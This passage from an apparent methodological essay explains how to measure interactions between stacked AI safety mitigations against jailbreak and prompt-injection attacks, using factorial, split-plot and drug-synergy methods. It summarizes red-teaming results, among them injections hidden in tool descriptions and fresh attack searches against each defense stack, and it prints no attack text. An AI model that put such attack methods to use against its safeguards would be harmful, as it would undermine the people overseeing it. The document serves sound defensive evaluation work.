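The cells should differ only in their mitigations. Yates points out that an old barley experiment at Rothamsted, an English research station, broke this rule. Each strip of plots received a different source of nitrogen, so if the soil improved steadily across the field, one source would appear better even if nitrogen had no effect. An AI evaluator makes the same mistake by testing the bare model on Monday and the full stack on Friday if the provider updates the model in between.

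Seemingly irrelevant details of a test can change the measured benefit of a defense. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested AI agents on 400 attacks hidden in descriptions of software tools. For one Llama model, changing a random seed in the test program changed 59 of the 400 outcomes, only because it changed the order of the listed tools. One defense repeats the user's task after every tool result, and its measured benefit was 4.5 points with one seed and 1.8 with another.

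They got a clearer answer by drawing eight new sets of tool orders and testing each set with and without the defense. The breach rate was lower with the defense for all eight sets, by 4.8 points on average. In a factorial experiment, the evaluator can use the same sets in all four cells.

Results can also vary between servers. On another benchmark, two copies of a model running with identical settings and the same seed disagreed on up to 116 of 397 cases. An evaluator should run all the cells on one server, mix their order so that any drift affects them equally, and repeat at least one cell unchanged to see how much results vary when the mitigations stay the same. If a provider controls the model and doesn't fix its version, the only practical protection is to run all the cells close together in time.

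Crashes need to be counted separately from failed attacks. Bounite and Iklassov tested a defense that puts markers around the user's task. It seemed to have no effect on a Mistral model, whose breach rate was about 30% with or without it. But the model's software had rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 defended cases, and the benchmark counted every rejection as a failed attack. Among cases that reached the model in all the runs, the defense raised the breach rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

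### Attacking each cell afresh

If attackers can adapt, the evaluator has to search for new attacks in every cell. Reusing prompts that worked on the bare model would overstate the effect of any mitigation that happens to block those prompts. Each search also needs the same budget, starting material and knowledge of the defenses.

Alotaibi and Ahmed started their searches against defended systems from prompts they had already found for the undefended model. A real attacker might do the same, but the undefended model received less search than the defended systems, so they treat its breach rate as a minimum.

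Understating the undefended model's breach rate can hide antagonism. Suppose a weak search breaches that model on 32% of requests, when a search with the same budget as those used on the defended versions would have reached 40%. The Bliss prediction for the pair rises from 5% to 6.25%, and the interaction ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.28. The evaluator should also decide in advance whether "equal budget" means equal queries, computing time or money, since a slow layer adds computing time to every query.

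A layer can look harmful under fresh attacks only because the search found stronger prompts, as the perturbation layer did on Llama-2. Running all the prompts from every search through every cell helps detect this. Fresh attacks are still the better measure of protection, because real attackers can search again.

### Why test stacks that nobody will deploy?

When a developer is deciding whether to release a system, it mostly makes sense to test only the full stack, because that is all users and attackers will encounter. The full-stack test measures the breach rate and false refusal rate that matter for this decision, and testing other cells leaves fewer attempts for it. With 2,000 independent attempts on the full stack, a breach rate of 16% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the developer divides the same attempts equally among eight cells, the standard error for the full stack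 rises to 2.3 points.

The two aims often call for the same extra attempts. The cell with the lowest breach rate usually adds the most uncertainty to the interaction ratio, and that cell is often the full stack. A developer can then run more attempts on the full stack to improve the estimates of both its breach rate and the interaction ratio.

Testing only the full stack can't show how to improve the system. In the eight-cell example, the full stack has a breach rate of 16%, which might be acceptable. Only the cell without rewriting shows that removing that layer would cut the rate to 8%. If the developer would rather repair the rewriting layer, the smaller stacks show where it does harm. Adding it raises the breach rate from 10% to 18% with the filter and from 20% to 24% with refusal training. Moving it behind the filter might prevent the first increase but probably not the second, and the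 developer would have to test the new order.

The other cells also show how much protection remains when a layer fails. If attackers learn to evade the filter completely, the breach rate in the example rises to 24%, the rate for refusal training and rewriting alone. A layer can also fail by accident, as when a software fault disconnected one in Bhowmik's memory defenses. A developer who has tested the system without that layer can decide in advance whether to keep the service running during an outage.

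Updates to the model are harder to plan for, because a mitigation can have opposite effects on different models. The markers that Bounite and Iklassov tested lowered one Qwen model's breach rate by about 8 points and raised another's by 18 to 20. Tests on the old model therefore can't guarantee that a layer will work on the new one. The developer can still use the old results to decide what to retest first, starting with the layers whose removal did the most damage and the pairs that interfered with each other.

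## How can many mitigations be tested without running every combination?

A full factorial needs 128 stacks for seven mitigations and 1,024 for ten. A fractional factorial runs a carefully chosen subset of them. The drawback is aliasing, which means some effects always change together in the chosen stacks, so the evaluator can measure only their sum.

### Four mitigations in eight runs

Suppose a developer has four mitigations: refusal training (A), a cautious system prompt (B), a layer that decodes disguised text (C) and a filter that reads the decoded text (D). *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) explains how to test only half of the 16 on/off combinations. The developer lists all eight settings of A, B and C, with + for on and − for off, then sets D in each row by multiplying the three signs as +1s and −1s. The breach rates below are invented and contain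 no measurement error.

| A | B | C | D = ABC | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | 65% |
| + | − | − | + | 35% |
| − | + | − | + | 45% |
| + | + | − | − | 35% |
| − | − | + | + | 45% |
| + | − | + | − | 35% |
| − | + | + | − | 45% |
| + | + | + | + | 15% |

These stacks are the bare model, the six pairs and the full stack. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemical experiment that used the same layout to test how acid, catalyst, temperature and monomer concentration affect a product's stability.

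The rule D = ABC is the design's generator. Any column multiplied by itself gives I, a column of plus signs, so multiplying both sides of the rule by D gives the defining relation, I = ABCD. Multiplying an effect by ABCD and canceling any letter that appears twice gives the effect's alias. AB becomes CD, so the interaction between A and B is aliased with the interaction between C and D. Likewise, AC is aliased with BD, AD with BC, and the main effect of A with the three-way interaction BCD.

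To estimate the AB interaction, the evaluator adds the breach rates from the rows where A and B have the same sign, subtracts the others, and halves the result:

$$\frac{(65 + 35 + 45 + 15) - (35 + 45 + 35 + 45)}{2} = 0$$

But C and D have matching signs in the same rows as A and B, so the calculation for CD is identical. The zero is the sum of the two interactions, and an evaluator who interpreted it as no interaction would miss both. In this example, A and B have an antagonism of +10 percentage points, because a cautious prompt adds less to a model that already refuses. C and D have a synergy of −10 points, because the filter catches more once the text is decoded.

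### Follow-up runs that separate the two

The remaining eight stacks follow the generator D = −ABC. They are the four single mitigations and the four trios.

| Stack | Breach rate | Stack | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | A, B, C | 30% |
| B | 50% | A, B, D | 30% |
| C | 60% | A, C, D | 20% |
| D | 60% | B, C, D | 30% |

In these stacks, C and D have opposite settings whenever A and B match, so the same calculation gives AB minus CD, which is 20 points. Since AB and CD add up to 0, AB is +10 points and CD is −10.

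Four follow-up runs, each testing one layer alone, can be enough if there are no three-way interactions. The main effects from the original eight runs predict breach rates of 45% for A alone and 55% for each of the others alone. The actual rates are 5 points lower than predicted for A and B, and 5 points higher for C and D. Subtracting the total gap (actual minus predicted) for A and B from the total for C and D again gives 20 points. Developers often have single-layer results already, but they can use them here only if the test conditions were the same. The shortcut is also less precise than testing all 16 stacks. With equal attempts per stack, its standard error for the AB interaction is about 1.4 times as large.

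### Resolution III, IV and V

Box and Hunter grade designs by resolution, the number of letters in the shortest term of the defining relation. In a higher-resolution design, the effects of interest are aliased only with interactions among more factors.

| Resolution | Main effects aliased with | Two-way interactions aliased with | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Two-way interactions | Main effects | 3 mitigations in 4 runs, C = AB |
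| IV | Three-way interactions | Each other | 4 mitigations in 8 runs, D = ABC |
| V | Four-way interactions | Three-way interactions | 5 mitigations in 16 runs, E = ABCD |

The resolution III example tests each mitigation alone and then the full stack, which a developer might do without thinking of it as a fractional factorial. In the earlier example, the breach rate was 20% with refusal training alone, 10% with the filter alone, 30% with the rewriting layer alone and 16% with all three. These rates average 23% with rewriting and 15% without it, so rewriting appears to raise the breach rate by 8 points. Its true main effect, across all eight stacks, was 2.5 points. The other 5.5 points are half of the 11-point interaction between refusal training and the filter.

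The half fraction of five mitigations is the smallest of these designs that suits a search for antagonism. Its defining relation is I = ABCDE, so AB is aliased with CDE, and none of the ten two-way interactions is aliased with another. The 16 stacks are the five single mitigations, the ten trios and the full stack, but not the bare model. The opposite half, with E = −ABCD, includes the bare model, the ten pairs and the five stacks that lack one mitigation, but not the full stack. A developer will usually want both the bare model and the full stack, and can add the missing one as a seventeenth run.

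This design can still mislead if three-way interactions are large. In the earlier example with three mitigations, the three-way interaction was −14 points. If C, D and E had an interaction like that, it would shift the estimate for AB by half that amount, or 7 points, and an 11-point antagonism would look like a 4-point one.

Larger stacks need more runs to reach the same resolution. According to *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US standards agency, eight factors need 64 runs for resolution V but only 16 for resolution IV.

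### Seven layers, two of them suspect

Box and Hunter also test seven factors in eight runs. They start from all eight settings of A, B and C and add D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. Each main effect is aliased with three two-way interactions, so the results are hard to interpret without more runs. If the evaluator repeats the eight runs with every switch reversed, the combined results separate all the main effects from the two-way interactions. Reversing only one layer's switch instead separates that layer's main effect and its six two-way interactions from the other main effects and two-way interactions, which is better when the evaluator suspects a particular layer.

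If two layers are suspected of interacting with others, the evaluator can use a 32-run design that NIST gives for eight factors. The design distinguishes every two-way interaction involving either of two chosen factors from all other two-way interactions. In the seven-layer stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the priming prompt and the perturbation layer are the natural suspects, because the other five layers only block. Making those two layers the chosen factors and leaving one of the other factors unused would let the evaluator distinguish the interactions of all eleven pairs that include either layer, by testing 32 stacks instead of 128.

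If the list of attacks is fixed, the evaluator can use even fewer runs. The evaluator runs the model under the four settings of the two suspect layers and records whether each blocking layer would stop each attack in each setting. An attack succeeds only if no active layer blocks it, so the evaluator can calculate the breach rates of all 128 stacks from those records. This method wouldn't reveal faults in how the layers are connected, and it doesn't work if attackers adapt to each stack.

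### Plackett-Burman designs

Plackett and Burman published a family of designs in 1946 that test many factors in very few runs. The number of runs is a multiple of four, and 12 runs are enough for up to 11 factors. NIST explains that each two-way interaction in these designs is correlated with the main effect of every factor outside the pair. In the 12-run design, each of these correlations is either +1/3 or −1/3.

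A 12-point antagonism between two of 11 mitigations would therefore shift the estimated main effects of the other nine by 2 points each, some up and some down. Shifts of that size hardly matter to a developer looking for the few mitigations that cut the breach rate by 20 points. NIST recommends the designs for this purpose, provided interactions are negligible compared with the important main effects.

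Twelve-run screening designs are much less useful for finding antagonism. Eleven mitigations form 55 pairs, but estimating the average and the 11 main effects already uses all 12 results. Antagonism between two mitigations adds small errors to the estimated main effects of the other nine, and the results can't be used to identify the pair responsible. Repeating the 12 runs with every mitigation's on/off setting reversed removes two-way interactions from the main-effect estimates, but the combined results still aren't enough to estimate all 55 interactions separately.

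### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

Fractional designs work well when three assumptions hold:

- **Sparsity:** only a few of the possible effects matter.
- **Hierarchy:** main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way interactions.
- **Heredity:** an interaction is more likely to matter if the factors in it have substantial main effects.

If one of the four mitigations in the eight-run design has no effects, the runs form a full factorial for the other three, covering every combination of them. Box and Hunter expect higher-order interactions to be small when responses vary smoothly or the options are similar, but they treat this as an assumption to check as results come in.

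*Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments* (Li, Sudarsanam and Frey, 2006) examined 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. About 41% of main effects were active, meaning large enough to stand out from the noise, compared with about 11% of two-way interactions. A two-way interaction was active about 33% of the time when both of its factors had active main effects, 4.5% when one did, and 0.5% when neither did. These figures support all three assumptions as tendencies. But if 11% of the 21 pairs in a seven-layer stack interacted, there would still be about two interactions.

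They also found that when experimenters use main effects to lower an outcome, interactions usually counteract those effects. Mitigations are meant to lower the breach rate, so by this pattern antagonism, measured in percentage points, should be more common than synergy.

#### Where safety stacks break the assumptions

When several layers each block attacks, their effects on an additive scale can violate sparsity completely. Suppose 80% of attacks succeed against the bare model, and each of four filters independently stops the same share of attacks. The table shows the size of every effect in percentage points on Box and Hunter's scale, where a two-way interaction is half the value given by the four-cell formula.

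| Effect | Each filter stops 50% | Each filter stops 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Two-way interaction | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Three-way interaction | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Four-way interaction | 0.6 | 6.6 |

All 11 interactions are present, even though no filter affects another. With the stronger filters, hierarchy barely holds either, because each order of effect is 82% as large as the one before it. The eight-run design would estimate each filter's main effect as a reduction of 20 points instead of 12, since it adds a three-way interaction to it. The two-way interactions are all positive, so aliased pairs would add up instead of canceling, and would falsely suggest severe antagonism.

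Analyzing the logarithm of the breach rate, which amounts to using the Bliss baseline, removes all 11 interactions. This is hard to do with very strong stacks, because most tests would record no breaches and the logarithm of zero is undefined. For example, four filters that each stop 90% would let through 0.008% of attacks, or about one in 12,500.

Crossover interactions can violate heredity. The rewriting layer's main effect was only 2.5 points, but its interactions with refusal training and the filter were 7 and 11 points. An evaluator who kept only the layers with large main effects might drop rewriting and miss the conflict. Any layer that changes text or model behavior should therefore stay in the experiment even if its main effect looks small.

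### Covering arrays

Software testers also face more combinations than they can run, but they usually want to find faults rather than estimate average effects. They often use a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings of any $t$ factors at least once. The number $t$ is the array's strength, and testing with $t = 2$ is called pairwise testing. In an example from *Combinatorial Testing*, 20 factors with five settings each have about 95 trillion combinations, but 45 tests can cover every pair of settings.

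If each layer can only be on or off, six tests can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair among up to ten layers. In one test, the tester turns every layer off. The tester then turns each layer on in three of the other five tests, using a different set of three for each layer. Any two of these sets share at least one test, so every pair of layers is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each layer in a pair is also on in at least one test where the other is off.

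#### How many factors a software fault involves

NIST researchers studied real failures to find out what strength of combinatorial testing is needed. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2016) report that studies from 1999 to 2004 traced most failures to one or two parameters, and progressively fewer to three or more. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports that two interacting variables trigger 70% to 95% of failures, and that six or fewer trigger practically all of them. Estimates vary, and LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of faults.

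An archived NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, found that failures in six studies involved at most four to six factors, but called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". Kuhn (2016) added more programs and still found no failure that involved more than six. This may be because programs rarely check many conditions at once. In 7,685 branching conditions from aircraft software, Kuhn found that the number of variables per condition had a similar distribution to the number of variables involved in each fault in untested software.

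This evidence applies well to the code that connects safety layers, where pairwise testing could catch faults like the broken connection to Bhowmik's reranker. The evidence applies much less to how a language model responds to a garbled request under a cautious prompt, because no explicit branching condition in the code determines the response.

#### Finding a fault and estimating an effect

If two layers crash whenever both are on, a single test with both on will reveal the fault, and the evaluator can then turn layers off to find the cause. An effect, however, is a difference between average rates, so the evaluator has to compare stacks in which the other layers are balanced. In the six-test array, any two layers are both on in only one or two tests, and other layers also change between tests. If the breach rate is 10 percentage points higher in one of those tests, the evaluator can't tell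 which layer or pair is responsible.

Before measuring any breach rates, a developer could use the six tests to check that every active layer returns a verdict. The requests should be harmless, so that every layer is likely to pass them. If an early filter blocked a request, the later layers would never run, and the test would not cover the intended pairs.

### When changing a mitigation is expensive

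The precision of an estimated effect depends mainly on the total number of attempts, so running fewer stacks doesn't necessarily reduce the number of attempts needed. Making 500 attempts on each of 16 stacks gives about the same precision as making 1,000 on each of eight, and it avoids aliasing. Running only a fraction of the stacks is worthwhile mainly when each one takes a lot of work to set up, for example because it needs a new attack search or a newly trained model.

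An engineer can switch off a filter in seconds, but removing refusal training means training another model. In a split-plot design, the evaluator trains a few models and tests each one with many runtime settings. Jones and Nachtsheim, in *Split-Plot Designs*, trace the idea to Fisher's farm experiments. A farmer might have to irrigate a whole field at once but could put different fertilizers on parts of it. The field is the whole plot, like a trained model, and each part is a split plot, like a runtime setting tested on that model.

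Suppose the evaluator trains three models with refusal training and three without, and tests each under all eight on/off combinations of three runtime layers. If a training run costs \$5,000 and a test costs \$200, the six training runs and 48 tests cost \$39,600. Training a new model for every test would bring the total to \$249,600.

#### Two error terms

The 48 results are not independent, because each group of eight shares a model. If one training run happens to produce an unusually cautious model, all eight of its breach rates will be low. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation between models trained in the same way, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single test result on a given model. The standard errors for this design are

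$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{training}} = \sqrt{\frac{4}{6}\left(\sigma_w^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{8}\right)}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{interaction}} = \sqrt{\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{48}}$$

The second formula is for the interaction between refusal training and one runtime layer. It doesn't include $\sigma_w$, because the evaluator measures the layer's effect within each model, where the model's overall caution cancels out. If $\sigma_w$ is 5 points and $\sigma$ is 2.2 points, the standard error is 4.1 points for the effect of training and 1.3 points for the interaction. An evaluator who treated all 48 results as independent would get about 1.6 and 3.2 points. They would be far too confident about the effect of training and likely to miss real interactions.

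Jones and Nachtsheim show the same mistake in an experiment on the corrosion of steel bars. Experimenters heated a furnace six times, twice at each of three temperatures, and each time put in four bars with different coatings. Treating the 24 results as independent gives a p-value of 0.852 for the interaction between temperature and coating, while the correct split-plot analysis gives 0.024. For temperature itself, the correct analysis raises the p-value from 0.003 to 0.209, so an apparently clear effect becomes one that chance could explain.

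An evaluator with only one model per training condition, as in *Defenses at Odds*, can't estimate $\sigma_w$, no matter how many prompts they use. A runtime layer may also work better on one model than on another trained the same way, so the evaluator should estimate $\sigma$ from how much each layer's effect varies between such models, not just from the number of prompts.

#### Fractions of a split-plot design

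If several mitigations require training, the evaluator can combine a split-plot design with a fractional one. Jones and Nachtsheim discuss a 16-run design with four factors that are hard to change and three that are easy to change. For four training mitigations and three runtime mitigations, this would mean training eight models and testing each under two runtime settings. Choosing the training and runtime fractions separately would leave the three runtime mitigations always on or off together, so the evaluator could not separate their effects. Letting the runtime settings depend partly on which training mitigations the model has avoids this and gives resolution IV.

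Because runtime settings are usually easy to test, a better plan for AI would be to test all of them on a fraction of the training combinations. The evaluator would train eight models, using D = ABC to choose the combinations, and test each under all eight runtime settings, for a total of 64 tests. Interactions between two training mitigations would still be aliased with each other, but every interaction between a training mitigation and a runtime layer, or between two runtime layers, would be clear of other two-way interactions. The plan trains only one model per recipe, so the evaluator would have to repeat some training runs to learn how much results vary between runs of the same recipe.

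## What does varying the strength of each mitigation reveal?

An on-off test compares a mitigation at one strength with no mitigation. Developers can adjust the strength of most mitigations, and two mitigations may conflict at some strengths but not at others.

Suppose a developer tests three amounts of safety training, each with and without an output filter. The breach rates are invented.

| Breach rate | No training | Light training | Heavy training |
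|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 60% | 40% | 12% |
| With filter | 15% | 20% | 3% |

An on-off test that compares heavy training with none finds no interaction under Bliss independence, because the filter leaves a quarter of the breaches in both cases. With light training, the filter leaves half of them, and the pair does worse than the filter alone. This may be because a lightly trained model gives vague but harmful answers that the filter doesn't recognize, while a heavily trained model refuses. If the developer later cut back the training to reduce false refusals, they would cause a reversal that the on-off test did not detect.

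The same problem arises with drugs. *Additive Dose Response Models* (Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes, 2019) points out that some common methods measure synergy only at a fixed effect or a fixed ratio of doses, so researchers have to repeat them at many effects or ratios to find every interaction.

### What developers can adjust

A classifier gives each conversation a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. With a stricter threshold, it stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared several of Anthropic's classifiers, with each threshold set so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the ordinary chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset.

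Developers can also vary the amount of safety training. The number of training examples is only a rough measure of its strength, because some examples have more effect than others. In one comparison in *DataRx* (2026), the average breach rate across three models was 25.2% with randomly chosen safety examples and 19.5% with examples chosen because the model's own answers were less safe than the reference answers.

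Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations to push the model toward some behavior, such as refusing. Its strength is the coefficient, the number that multiplies the pattern.

The share of cases that go to human review is another adjustable strength. Anthropic's production system works similarly, but it sends cases to a classifier instead of a person. A probe that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

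Some settings, such as the wording of a system prompt, have no natural order from weak to strong. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses a program to search over prompts and filter settings, and scores each configuration on breach rates, harmful answers to benign prompts, and delay. A search like this can find a good configuration without showing whether its parts interact.

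### Loewe additivity

Bliss independence predicts the combined effect of two given doses. Loewe additivity instead predicts which combinations of doses will produce a given effect. Suppose 10 mg of drug A alone or 20 mg of drug B alone halves a patient's pain. If the drugs differ only in potency, 5 mg of A with 10 mg of B should also halve it, because each is half the dose needed on its own.

In general, let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the doses that produce the chosen effect alone. Without an interaction, any combination of doses $d_A$ and $d_B$ that produces the same effect should satisfy

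$$\frac{d_A}{D_A} + \frac{d_B}{D_B} = 1$$

If you plot the dose of A on one axis and the dose of B on the other, these combinations form a straight line. An isobole is a line that joins all the combinations with the same effect. The pair is synergistic if the measured isobole bends toward the origin, because smaller doses are enough, and antagonistic if it bends outward. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* traces this kind of analysis to Fraser in the late 1800s, well before Loewe published the method.

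The combination index is the left-hand side of the equation, calculated for a combination that someone has actually measured:

$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{d_A}{D_A} + \frac{d_B}{D_B}$$

A value below 1 means synergy and a value above 1 means antagonism. In the version by Chou and Talalay, which *Drug combination studies and their synergy quantification using the Chou-Talalay method* (2010) explains, researchers estimate $D_A$ and $D_B$ by fitting the median-effect equation to each drug:

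$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{D}{D_m}\right)^m$$

Here $f$ is the fraction affected at dose $D$, $D_m$ is the dose that affects half, and $m$ is the steepness of the curve. According to ComboSyn's *Key References for Dose-Effect Analysis from Chou et al*, a dose-effect curve for each drug alone is "always required". An on-off test measures only one dose of each, so it can't supply the index.

### The sham combination

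The sham combination checks a baseline by pairing a drug with itself, which should show no interaction.

Under Loewe additivity, a drug combined with itself shows no interaction, whatever the shape of its dose curve. If 10 mg produces the effect, so do two doses of 5 mg, and the combination index is 5/10 + 5/10 = 1. Under Bliss independence, the same combination shows no interaction only if each extra milligram removes the same fraction of what is left.

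Two identical copies of a filter also look antagonistic under Bliss, although they don't interact. Loewe doesn't solve this, because two copies at a weak setting don't block as much as one at a strong setting. Suppose the filter reaches the target breach rate only at a threshold that refuses 4% of harmless requests. Two copies that each refuse 2% block exactly what one of them blocks, so they miss the target, and at least one copy has to be set to 4%. If both are, the Loewe index is 4/4 + 4/4 = 2, which indicates strong antagonism, even though the second copy refuses no additional harmless requests.

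Other mitigations can be split into smaller doses that together have the same effect as the full dose, as a drug can. Adding a steering pattern twice at the same point in the model, with a coefficient of 0.2 each time, is the same as adding it once with 0.4. Two teams that each review a different 10% of conversations cover 20%, just as one larger team would. If the teams pick conversations independently, they overlap on 1% and cover 19%, which is what Bliss predicts. Before choosing a baseline, an evaluator should therefore work out what happens when a mitigation is combined with itself.

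### False refusals as the dose

Filters have no milligrams, but an evaluator can use false refusals as the dose. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. To bring the breach rate down to 5%, filter A alone has to refuse 4% of harmless requests, and filter B alone has to refuse 6%. Together they reach 5% when each has a threshold that would refuse 2% by itself. The index is

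$$\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{6} = 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83$$

This is synergy by Loewe's standard. The calculation is valid only if each filter can reach a 5% breach rate alone and breaches fall steadily as its threshold gets stricter. The evaluator must also use the same attacks, harmless requests and grading throughout.

False refusals must also behave like amounts that can be added. Lederer and colleagues note that a synergy score can change when researchers transform the dose scale, for example by taking logarithms. If the evaluator used the square root of the false refusal rate as the dose, the index would be about 1.28, and the same filters would look antagonistic. The raw threshold is an even more arbitrary scale, because a classifier's scores can be stretched without changing any of its decisions.

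The index is also sensitive to measurement error. If filter A really needed 3 points of false refusals instead of 4, the index would be 0.67 + 0.33 = 1, which would no longer indicate synergy.

An index below 1 doesn't show that the filters make each other more effective, since they may just catch different attacks. The pair might also be antagonistic under Bliss. Suppose 80% of attacks succeed with no filter, 10% with only A at its 2-point setting, and 15% with only B at its own. Bliss predicts 0.10 × 0.15 / 0.80, or about 1.9%, for the pair, so the measured 5% counts as antagonism. *Testing Additivity in Lead and Benzo[a]pyrene-induced Neurodegeneration in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2026) describes the reverse case, an isobole that is synergistic relative to Bliss and antagonistic relative to Loewe.

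#### What the pair costs users

Each dose in the index is the share of harmless requests that one filter would refuse alone, so the index doesn't account for overlap between the two filters' refusals. If the filters refuse completely different harmless requests, the pair refuses 4%, the same share filter A needs to refuse to reach the same breach rate by itself. Filter B would then add no benefit on this test, even though the index is 0.83. If the filters refuse the same harmless requests, the pair refuses only 2% and is clearly better than filter A alone.

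A developer can get a more useful answer by fixing the total false refusal rate and comparing breach rates. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a probe and a separate classifier, combining them by taking a weighted average of their scores. At the same 0.1% refusal rate, the combination let through fewer of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts than either alone. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, which favors the combination, but equal weights did almost as well. The classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with a second classifier's, which suggests that the combination did better because the probe and classifier detected different things.

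### Mapping the whole surface

The combination index describes one pair of settings at one target. Response-surface methods, which Box and Wilson introduced in 1951, estimate the outcome across a whole range of settings. For two mitigations, the usual model is quadratic:

$$y = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{11}x_1^2 + b_{22}x_2^2 + b_{12}x_1x_2$$

Here $y$ is the breach rate, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of the two mitigations, from −1 (off) to +1 (full strength). The squared terms describe curvature, such as when the first increase in a filter's strictness lowers the breach rate more than later ones. The cross term, $b_{12}$, describes how the effect of one mitigation changes as the other gets stronger. With this coding, $b_{12}$ is a quarter of the interaction from the four-cell formula.

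An on-off experiment can't estimate the squared terms. NIST's *Response surface designs* gives a simple check, which compares the result at the center point, where both mitigations are at half strength, with the average of the four on-off combinations. A clear difference means the surface is curved, but it doesn't show which mitigation is responsible.

A central composite design can separate them. It consists of the four corners, several runs at the center, and four axial points, at which one mitigation changes while the other stays at half strength. *Chapter 11. Supplemental Text Material*, a supplement to a statistics textbook, recommends three to five center runs, for a total of 11 to 13 runs. The axial points often lie outside the range of the corners, which gives each mitigation five levels. But a mitigation can't be weaker than "off", so if the lowest corner already means "off", a safety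 evaluator would usually put the axial points at the corners' lowest and highest strengths (−1 and +1) and use three levels.

#### Reading the fitted surface

Suppose $x_1$ is steering strength, $x_2$ is filter strictness, and the fitted breach rate in percent is

$$y = 20 - 6x_1 - 8x_2 + 5x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 4x_1x_2$$

These numbers are invented too. The surface gives a breach rate of 44% with neither mitigation, 24% with steering alone, 20% with the filter alone and 16% with both. A developer who tested only those four combinations would run both at full strength. But with the filter at full strength, the breach rate is lowest, at 12.8%, when steering is at 60% of its full strength ($x_1 = 0.2$). Without the filter, full steering is best. The best steering strength falls as the filter gets stricter because the cross term is positive.

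The cross term measures departure from the additive baseline if the model is fitted to breach rates in percentage points, and from the Bliss baseline if it is fitted to their logarithms. Using logarithms also keeps the predicted breach rates from being negative.

A contour line on the surface joins settings with equal breach rates, so it is an isobole. *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm* describes software that draws these contours and tests whether the model fits the data. The test matters because a quadratic can bend only once in each direction and will fit a sudden jump badly.

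Pharmacologists have developed their own surface models, with curves that suit drugs better than a quadratic does. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* (Twarog, Connelly and Shelat, 2020) compared index methods with surface models on simulated and real data. It found that index methods were unstable and biased by experimental conditions, while surface models such as BRAID were more consistent.

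### Potency and efficacy

A drug can become stronger by achieving the same effect at a lower dose (potency) or a larger effect at the highest dose (efficacy). *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* (Wooten, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) argues that traditional measures of synergy mix the two, which can hide important interactions.

MuSyC starts with an S-shaped curve for each drug alone, the Hill equation:

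$$E = E_1 + \frac{E_0 - E_1}{1 + (d/C)^h}$$

In terms of safety, $E_0$ is the breach rate with no mitigation, $E_1$ is the lowest rate the mitigation can reach at any strength, $C$ is the strength that achieves half of that reduction, and $h$ is the steepness. For two drugs, MuSyC fits a surface with extra parameters for their interaction. The parameter $\alpha$ is the factor by which one drug changes the other's potency. There are two of these, because A may strengthen B while B weakens A. The parameter $\beta$ compares the pair's lowest rate, $E_3$, with the lowest rate of the better drug, $E_{\text{best}}$:

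$$\beta = \frac{E_{\text{best}} - E_3}{E_0 - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose the breach rate is 80% with no mitigation, 30% with the strongest steering, 20% with the strictest filter and 10% with both. Then $\beta$ is (20 − 10)/(80 − 20), or about 0.17, so the pair has synergistic efficacy. Suppose also that the filter alone achieves half its effect at 1 point of false refusals, but needs 2 points when steering is at full strength. Steering halves the filter's potency, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. An on-off test at full strength would show only the gain in efficacy, but a developer who wants few false refusals may care more about the loss of potency.

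Real drugs show this pattern. Wooten and colleagues found that dexamethasone and an experimental cancer drug, mk-8669, were antagonistic in potency but synergistic in efficacy in colorectal cancer cells. In one strain of malaria, mefloquine made halofantrine more potent while halofantrine made mefloquine less potent, and a single Bliss score did not show these opposite effects.

A positive $\beta$ shows only that, at full strength, the two mitigations together outperform the better one alone. Two filters can do this just by catching different attacks.

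#### The case against the older measures

Wooten and colleagues also reject the sham combination as a test of baselines. They argue that different drugs generally don't combine the way a drug combines with itself, so a baseline built to pass the test gives wrong results for real pairs. In their analysis, such baselines exaggerate synergy for drugs with shallow dose curves and antagonism for drugs with steep ones. They trace the same bias in the combination index to an error in its derivation, which disappears only when the dose curves have a steepness of 1.

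They also object to the index because it relies on the median-effect equation, which assumes that a large enough dose has a complete effect. If some attacks get past a safety filter at every usable threshold, the fitted curve and the index will both be wrong.

MuSyC needs data at several strengths. Wooten and colleagues recommend measuring the four corners of the dose grid, and also measuring each drug near its half-effect dose, both alone and with a very high dose of the other. The number of interaction parameters grows from 5 for two drugs to 22 for three, and by the same formula a seven-layer stack would have 1,002.

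### Where the analogy with drugs breaks down

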